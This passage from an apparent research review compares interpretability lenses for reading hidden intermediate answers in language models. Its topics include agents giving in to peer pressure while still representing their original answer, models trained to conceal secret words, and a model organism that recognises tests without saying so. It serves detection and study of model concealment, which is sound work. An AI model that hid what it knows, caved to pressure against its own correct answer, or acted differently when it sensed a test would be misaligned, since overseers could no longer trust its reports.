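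Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They checked how highly each lens ranked this word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets, including multi-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four, which included arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the intermediate words on two sets. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for it.

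The order reversed when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's weaker prediction as a strength, since that lens is meant to show what the model is computing. An override, however, requires Canberra both to be present in the vector and to be a possible next word.

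In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that the two properties involve different directions. They edited the vectors of Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, on prompts asking for a country's capital. Pushing the vector at the answer position along another capital's logit lens direction made that city the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layer 7 on. The Jacobian direction did so only from layer 28. But when they swapped one country's direction for another's at the position of the country's name at layer 20, the model gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases with the Jacobian directions and 2% with the logit lens directions.

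The pushes were as long as the vector itself, so they don't show how the model normally reaches its answer. Still, they suggest that at the answer position, the logit lens measures something closer to how ready an answer is to be written, while the Jacobian lens is better at finding information that later computation will use.

### When the last layers turn to the next word

Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three ranges. Up to about layer 38, Jacobian lens readings are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they show concepts that often persist over several positions in the text. Above that range, the readings switch to the word the model is about to write, and all three lenses converge.

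In one example, the model had to think about citrus fruit while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top reading became "edly", the rest of the word. The model had succeeded at both tasks, and "orange" and "edly" never competed as answers to a question. But a researcher who tracked only "orange" would see it ranked first and then replaced by another token just before the output, as in an override.

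The same thing could happen with the capital of Australia. The middle layers might show "Canberra" and the last layers "The" or a line break, because that is how the reply begins. So it matters which token takes over. If it is another answer, matched prompts can show whether the user's remark contributed to the change. Even then, Canberra may be part of what the model represents about the question while the last layers prepare to write "Sydney". In that case the readings would meet the definition of an override, but the late flip would show where the model prepares its output, not when it chose between the cities.

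This plausibly explains some of the late changes in earlier studies, such as those Datta and colleagues found in the last layer or two when models counted letters. It fits Rana's study of forbidden words less clearly, because the successes and failures there separated about 79% of the way up, which is before the final range starts in Sonnet 4.5, although it may start elsewhere in Rana's Qwen model. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

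They located the boundaries mainly from statistics of the Jacobian lens, so the layer ranges could partly reflect that method. One experiment without the lens supports the lower boundary. They gave the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the internal vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. There is no similar experiment for the upper boundary, which matters more for late flips. But the readings must shift to the next word at some point, because the last layer's vector determines that word.

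### Objections to the Jacobian lens

In an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens showed no advantage over the logit lens. It ranked the model's next token lower at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

This part of the result agrees with the original comparison, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. The test didn't measure whether the lens could find intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later positions.

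The GPT-2 test also showed how a bad decoder can score well. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top predictions over 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler. Such tokens are often correct in ordinary text, so a lens can rank the next token well without using any information from the vector.

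Results on larger models are more favourable to the Jacobian lens. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He found the comparison of lenses persuasive and would choose the Jacobian lens over the logit lens in practice. Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens read answers one or two layers earlier in Gemma.

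The Jacobian lens has to be adapted for some architectures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. The readings were useless when the target was the final state, as in a standard transformer, and became meaningful only with a separate target for each part of the computation.

Averaging can also lose information when the effect of a vector depends on its context. Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranked country names first or second at their own positions from layer 1 on. For the words in their antonym and translation tasks, the typical rank at layer 4 was about 200, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. An answer with one main meaning, such as "Canberra", should cause few problems, but one with several, such as "flat", could be present long before the lens shows it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs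 Through Lenses* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked when an average Jacobian is a good summary of the later layers at all. They compared it with the best linear prediction of the later final vectors, whose matrix is

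W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where h is the vector at layer l and y is the average final vector at the same and later positions. If h has a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional bell curve), the average Jacobian equals W*. A one-dimensional example shows why the distribution matters. Let y = h³. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope of the curve is 3, and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. If h is always either −1 or 1, the slope of the curve at both points is still 3, but the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1.

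The linear approximation's error comes from the curvature of the later computation and from the departure of h from a Gaussian distribution. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the output in Qwen3-8B. This would explain why the lens fails in early layers, and it means readings from middle layers are less exact than those near the end.

Their result may weaken the case for the Jacobian lens less than it seems to. The best linear prediction of the final vectors resembles what a tuned lens learns, and such a predictor can hide intermediate answers, but the Jacobian can differ from it even if every vector is Gaussian. Their analysis treats the final vector as a function of one earlier vector alone. In a transformer, the final vector also depends on the vectors at other positions. The Jacobian holds those fixed, whereas a prediction can use their correlations with h. In the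 toy example, the two differ because the mark predicts the rise of Sydney without causing it.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size. In late layers, a vector's effect on its own position is especially prominent, which supports the idea that these layers mainly prepare the next word.

The effects on later positions create a problem for studying overrides. If a model replies "Sydney, although Canberra is the official capital", the Jacobian lens could show Canberra where the answer begins because the word comes later in the sentence, even if it was never a candidate for the first word. Restricting the average to effects on the same position would avoid this. In Qwen3-8B, the restriction reduced the average number of readings that contained an intermediate concept from 18.7 to 17.1, so the restricted version loses little when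 used to study which answer the model is about to give.

### Patchscopes and missed answers

Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode a vector. The researcher inserts a vector from one run into a second prompt designed to make the model put the vector's content into words. The second prompt might read "cat → cat, 12 → 12, hello → hello, x →", with the vector replacing the one at "x". The model runs its remaining layers on the inserted vector, and the words it writes are the reading. Deng's transplants into a neutral prompt use the same idea.

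The advantage is that the vector passes through real layers instead of a matrix that approximates them. But those layers can also add content that the vector didn't hold. If the vector represents only "the capital of Australia", the second run could retrieve "Canberra" on its own. When Variengien and Winsor moved a question's vector into a new story, later layers retrieved an answer in this way.

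In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. After each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. To validate this measure, they compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models and seven sets of questions.

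| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens detects the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

At middle depth, only Patchscopes detected the answer in the remaining 24.4% of steps. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses answers but almost never detects one that isn't there. They add that their estimates of how well the written reasoning matches the model's internal state are therefore lower bounds. This doesn't follow, because a step counts as a match if the lens misses an answer before the text states it. Detecting the answer would turn the step into a mismatch and lower the estimate.

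The middle-layer figures would look the same if the lens had never detected an answer. It would agree with Patchscopes whenever Patchscopes also found nothing (75.6%), and it would never find an answer that Patchscopes missed. Li and colleagues don't report how often each method detected an answer in this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, more than 80% of the rise in the correct answer's probability in Llama-3.1-8B came in the last 13% of layers in most tests, so lens readings above 0.3 at middle depth were probably rare.

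At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's prediction, so the disagreement in the final layers can't be simply a failure of the lens to decode that prediction. When only Patchscopes yields the answer there, the vector may contain information that the model isn't about to use, or the second run may have computed the answer.

Li and colleagues also trained a tuned lens, which agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four tests. But they trained it on only 30 examples, and high agreement is easy to reach if both lenses usually show no answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, likewise found no significant change when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens. Its tuned lens started as a copy of the logit lens, and the check used a single training run.

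In other results, the logit lens overstates a conflict. In Deng's negation experiments, for example, Llama's apparent lean towards the wrong answer almost vanished when the same vectors were decoded with a neutral prompt. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the measures differ. Li and colleagues required one particular word to receive 30% of the probability over the whole vocabulary, which an unsuitable decoder rarely produces by accident. Deng measured which of two answers scored higher, without any minimum, and a small distortion can reverse the order of two low scores, as in the earlier toy example of changing coordinates. The logit lens can therefore miss answers by Li and colleagues' measure and exaggerate conflicts by Deng's, even in the same layer.

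### When decoders agree or disagree

How the decoders disagree can suggest what to test next. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" and at least one decoder shows "Canberra" in a middle layer.

| Readings of the middle layer | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Logit and Jacobian lenses show Canberra, tuned lens shows Sydney | The tuned lens anticipates a later change |
| Only the logit lens shows Canberra | The layer uses other coordinates, or the lens favours the word regardless of the prompt |
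| Only the Jacobian lens shows Canberra | Later layers can turn the vector into Canberra, or the model tends to write the word later |
| Only Patchscopes shows Canberra | The lenses can't decode the vector, or the second run retrieved the answer |

Agreement between the three lenses is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements. All three use the model's unembedding matrix and read single tokens, so they can all miss an answer that has no token of its own. They also become identical at the last layer. *Silent Dissent*, which used both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to study agents under peer pressure, leaves out that layer for this reason.

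Agreement in the middle layers is more informative, especially when wrong answers are used as a control. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step and examined the vectors before it had written any reasoning. The correct answer was a top reading for 89–92% of questions that required only retrieval, while comparable wrong answers were top readings for at most 5%. Such a large difference makes it unlikely that the correct answer ranked highly by chance or because the lens ranks every plausible answer highly.

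But a word that several decoders can read may play no part in producing the answer. Zahedi and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. At the answer position, the Jacobian lens showed "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin". Texas was only a step towards Austin, although the sequence looks like one answer overtaking another. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the position of "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model used the state there. Over a larger set of such questions, the same kind of edit showed that the model did not use the state at the answer position, even though the lens could read it.

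## Tests in which the hidden answer is known in advance

Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and no decoder finds Canberra in any layer. The model may never have retrieved Canberra in that run, may have retrieved it and then lost it, or may hold it in a form that the decoders can't translate. A positive control, a test in which the researcher already knows the hidden answer, helps to separate these cases. If the method can't find a known answer, its failure to find an unknown one is little evidence that the answer is absent.

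### A control that failed

Ni and Zou began the work behind *Silent Dissent* with multiple-choice questions. A language model acting as an agent in a written discussion chose a letter, other agents contradicted it, and the researchers read the model's layers at the point where it gave its next answer. When agents gave in, their original letter ranked first in only about 6% of cases. Taken alone, this suggests that nearly all of them had changed their minds.

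In the control, a coordinator told the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. Nobody tried to persuade the agent, so the researchers knew its own letter differed from the one it reported. At a layer fixed in advance, the agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. We therefore can't use the 6% to determine how many agents changed their minds.

The zero could mean either that the reading missed the letter or that there was no letter to find. A model instructed to write "B" can do so without computing which letter matches its own answer. Research on how models handle option letters makes this second explanation plausible.

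### From an answer to its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to identify the winning option in four-option science questions. In both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, the probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the request for an answer. At the tokens just before the answer, they became reliable only in late layers.

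To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in their original order. At the line break, the same probes still found the position of the right text but not its new letter. Near the answer, they found the letter but no longer the position. The models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter later, a step Wong and colleagues call binding.

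An intervention supports this order. At the line break after each option, the models carry a signal for whether that option is correct. In prompts where the correct option and a wrong one had swapped letters, the researchers moved this signal to the option that now had the correct option's original letter. This restored 87% of that letter's lost score in Llama and 45% in Qwen. However, replacing the signal at the end of the list, which marks the overall winner, had almost no effect, so later layers may not read the choice from that position.

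*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also found a delay at the answer position. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, activation patching showed that layer 24 settles which letter the model will give, but the letter's logit lens score rose most at layers 26 and 29. At layer 29, the feed-forward part raised the scores of all four letters about equally, and the attention heads separated them.

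When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave a noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the real labels at layer 29. If "A" leads at one of the earlier layers, the trajectory meets the definition of an override, even though the model can't have been about to choose option A, because the prompt contained no such option. The letter probably stood for a position in the list.

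Under user pressure, the late layer at which the user's letter overtakes the other may therefore be where the model looks up a letter. The model may have chosen between Canberra and Sydney earlier or at another position in the prompt. A user who says "the answer is B" might also influence only the lookup. One could test this by having the user name the city instead and shuffling the letters.

### Reading a step that nobody mentions

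After the failed control, Ni and Zou looked for an intermediate step instead of the answer itself. One of their statements asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To reach Madrid, the model first has to identify Spain, which they call the *bridge*. The model completes the statement alone, and then three scripted peers assert the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which is the answer to another statement whose bridge is Italy. The model answers again, and the researchers read the vector at the position where this second answer begins. By that point, nobody in the conversation has written "Spain" or "Italy".

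The researchers used only facts for which the model could complete both steps separately as well as the whole statement. This was true of 3–9% of the 45,595 statements in their main source. The agent also had to give the right answer when it was alone. The researchers therefore knew which bridge to look for, but not whether the agent would retrieve it again.

The score is the share of cases in which the bridge is among a lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens, minus the same share for a control, such as a country from an unrelated statement. A score of 0 means the bridge appears no more often than the control. The vocabularies have 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so the top 100 is less than 0.1% of the vocabulary.

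Ni and Zou used a development set to choose the layers and types of question for each of four models, then preregistered these choices and their hypotheses. No bridge appeared in both the development set and the test set. Fixing the layers in advance prevented them from searching many layers for a favourable test result.

The table shows average scores for agents that gave in. In the last column, the words "(answer submitted)" replace the agent's earlier answer in the conversation.

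| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In three models, agents that wrote the majority's answer often still had their original bridge in these layers. A study that used only the logit lens with this threshold would have found almost nothing. Llama's score was above zero but negligible.

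The last column shows that all four models still had the bridge when their earlier answer was hidden, so they must have computed it from the question. They also had it when they had never answered before. Working backwards from the earlier answer, for example from "Madrid" to Spain, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%.

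The two Qwen3.5-4B scores come from very different sets of questions. The 0.85 score is based on only 54 cases, while the 0.43 score is based on 591. In the 54 cases, the bridge was already unusually easy to read before the peers spoke.

### What weakens the result

The advantage of the Jacobian lens depends partly on how Ni and Zou measured it. For Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma, they selected layers where that lens found the bridge in agents answering alone. For Qwen3.6-27B, the same rule selected only layer 62 of 64, where the two lenses did equally well. They then wrote a second rule, selecting layers where the Jacobian lens did better, and used it for this model and Llama. They recorded the change before the test and chose the layers using agents that nobody had contradicted. But for these two models, the test could show only whether the Jacobian lens kept its advantage after the agent gave in.

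The threshold of 100 also affects how the lenses compare. Suppose the Jacobian lens ranks Spain 80th and the control country 8,000th, while the logit lens ranks them 150th and 15,000th. Both lenses place Spain a hundred times higher than the control, but only the Jacobian lens's rank counts as a hit. When Ni and Zou compared the ranks directly, the difference between the lenses remained in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma. The Jacobian lens ranked the bridge above the control in all four models.

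So the evidence that the bridge survives is stronger than the evidence that finding it requires the Jacobian lens. The bridge also rarely ranks near the top. With a threshold of 10 instead of 100, the score was 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 in the other models.

A low score doesn't show that an agent has abandoned the bridge. On the development set, the coordinator again told agents what to answer, regardless of what they believed. The bridge then scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48–0.79 when those three answered alone. The order gave the agents no reason to change their minds. Apparently they didn't work out their own answer again. The zero for option letters may have the same cause.

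A high score also doesn't show that the bridge affects what the agent writes. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the bridge's Jacobian lens direction to the vector at the answer position. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a less clear difference because their uncertainty ranges touch. In Gemma the intervention did no better than the control, and in Llama it never worked. The method can change the output, since adding the direction of the original *answer* restored that answer in 66–98% of cases. Ni and Zou picked the best strength after running the tests, so the Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high.

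So Spain can be present during the second answer without the model reaching Madrid. In the Qwen models, increasing the support for Spain was sometimes enough to bring Madrid back, so the step from Spain to Madrid still worked.

If agents' hidden answers are often better than their stated ones, the most common hidden answer should be right more often than the most common stated answer. Ni and Zou tested this with three copies of each model debating freely. They defined each agent's "hidden vote" as the candidate answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest. After the first round of debate, the most common stated answer was right slightly more often than the most common hidden vote in every model, for example 76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B. Hidden votes did better only later, in Qwen3.6-27B, where stated accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44% while hidden-vote accuracy stayed at 66–69%. Most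 of the agents that went wrong had switched to answers no peer had given, so conformity doesn't explain the drop.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also know the hidden answer in advance by training a model to hide a chosen one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without ever saying it. The word didn't appear in the training texts or the prompts, so the model had to infer it. Because the hints fit the word, the model must use it in some way while writing them.

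The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, where they had often seen the secret word, and averaged each token's probability over the whole response. They left out words the model had written. The secret was the top candidate in 16.5% of responses and among the top five in 35%. For 75% of the models, it was among the top five in at least one of ten responses.

The lens thus missed the word in most responses, even though the responses contained hints about it. Averaging may be one reason, since the word's probability often peaked at only a few positions, such as "a" or "the". Another language model that saw only the responses did better, guessing the word from 54.5% of them and at least once for 95% of the models.

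*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) later added models that conceal the user's gender or an encoded instruction. A second language model tried to guess each secret, with or without a list of the top logit lens tokens. On ordinary prompts, the list usually helped. Lists from the same model before secrecy training didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful tokens came from the planted secret rather than from the prompt alone.

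When someone asked directly for the secret word, the lens and all the other methods largely failed. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the word. Similarly, a model under pressure from a user may agree that Australia's capital is Sydney without retrieving the capital, and then no decoder would find Canberra at that point.

Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. In an earlier draft of that paper, the interpretability methods did unrealistically well on the secret-word models because the narrow training had left biases in their internal vectors. The researchers then mixed ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* studied this problem more broadly by planting three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods. Models with the same quirk showed it about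 equally often, but the two lenses detected it much more easily in some models than in others. It was usually much harder to detect in models that had learned it from another model's responses. We can therefore infer little from the detection rate for one planted secret about answers that a model suppresses for other reasons.

The choice of words to look for also affects the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model with a trained-in marker for recognising that a prompt is a test. With one word list, Jacobian lens readings predicted the marker with a median AUC of 0.531, hardly better than guessing. An extended list raised the median to 0.717.

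### Calculations behind a row of dots

Researchers can look for several hidden values at once when a calculation has known steps. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put a row of dots between the question and the answer. The models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Both are far larger than most models in studies of overrides.

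The dots carry no content, but they give the model more positions to compute at. With such filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums with one retrieved fact, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations.

In the example, the hidden values are 74 and 6. The researchers used the logit lens to read the upper half of the layers at every dot. They subtracted each token's average over all questions, which removes tokens that rank highly whatever the question, and added up what remained. They then checked, on questions the model had answered correctly, whether the hidden values were among the top two candidates.

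When DeepSeek had to retrieve one number, that number appeared in the logit lens output 85% of the time. When a model had to retrieve two, both appeared 35% of the time in DeepSeek and 74% in Kimi. The wrong numbers that appeared instead were often other quantities from the same calculation, such as the sum, or were off by one.

Detection rose to 82–94% when a language model judge interpreted the 50 highest-ranked tokens. In DeepSeek's two-number sums, it rose from 35% to 82%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects values from the list rather than inferring them from its own knowledge. Their control only partly supports this, because the judge still named the true numbers 39% of the time after they replaced both in the list with random ones. It could infer them from element names that remained in the list (tungsten, for example, has atomic number 74). For these sums, 35% is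 the safer estimate of what the lens itself shows.

The readable values also affected the answer. In one question's run, the researchers replaced what later positions can read from the dots with the same information from another question's run. This made the other question's answer much more likely. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all of them, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. In DeepSeek, a Jacobian lens found the values at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with nearly the same accuracy. The Jacobian lens's advantage in *Silent Dissent* therefore doesn't extend to every hidden value.

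When DeepSeek gave a wrong sum, the lens still showed both numbers at the dots, but the correct total never appeared. The model had apparently retrieved 74 and 6 but failed to add them, so it had no correct answer to override.

### Representing and believing

*Silent Dissent* applies the term "silent dissent" to agents that give in but still represent their original bridge. It adds that "dissent" means a represented premise, not a belief. Models represent many things that have no bearing on what they would endorse. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere. Probes on the residual stream could also identify the colours and number of the other objects, which the question did not mention.

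Even a representation that bears on the question may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) compares belief with imagining. Both represent the world in some way, but only a belief is defective when false. The lens doesn't distinguish between them. In at least three of the models, Italy's score was about 0.3 or more higher when Ni and Zou asked agents to *assume* that the bridge was Italy than when a peer mentioned it.

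Agents that gave in also had the bridge behind their peers' answer in their readings more often than the control, with scores of 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma. If Spain in the readings meant that the agent privately believed its first answer, Italy would have to mean it believed the second. Ni and Zou didn't test whether single agents had both bridges in their readings at once.

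*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, it should be right about things the model knows, fit logically with related representations, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. *Silent Dissent* selected facts the model knew, so it met the accuracy condition by design. It covered only countries, cities and universities, and it didn't test whether an agent with Spain in its layers also represented other facts that follow from that answer. The injections give some evidence of use, but only in the Qwen models.

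Even with interventions, it is hard to establish that a model uses the information it holds. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) studied Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. The model accepted false statements about 18 of 25 facts when a question took them for granted and asked about something else. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted false statements about only one to four of the facts.

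The true name was among the top ten tokens in 25 of 29 such errors with the Jacobian lens and in 21 with the logit lens. Davide and Collovà don't report how often comparable wrong names reached the top ten. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens also showed other painters at an early layer, so Leonardo's name may have ranked highly just because it is related to the topic.

Removing the false name's direction from layers 19 to 29 restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing the direction of the true name, an unrelated word or a random direction restored it in none. The false name was therefore sustaining the error. But the test included only cases where the lens had found the true name, so it can't show that finding the name predicts recovery. The model might also have retrieved the true name afresh once the false one was blocked.

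They also trained a probe that distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored no answers, and they conclude from this that the model doesn't use this information to choose its words. That doesn't follow, because if the direction marks a premise as false, removing it should make the model less likely to correct the error. Strengthening the direction would have been a better test.

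One could look for signs of the model's attitude to a statement as well as its content. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted how often words related to falsity appeared in Jacobian lens readings while a model wrote. False statements raised the count well above its usual level in the original model. They did so too in a model trained on a different false fact, so the method could still detect disbelief after training. In a model trained to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true, false facts looked the same as true ones. We would expect this if the model believed them, but it might also happen if the model only supposed them for the sake of the conversation, because it can suppose something without calling it false.
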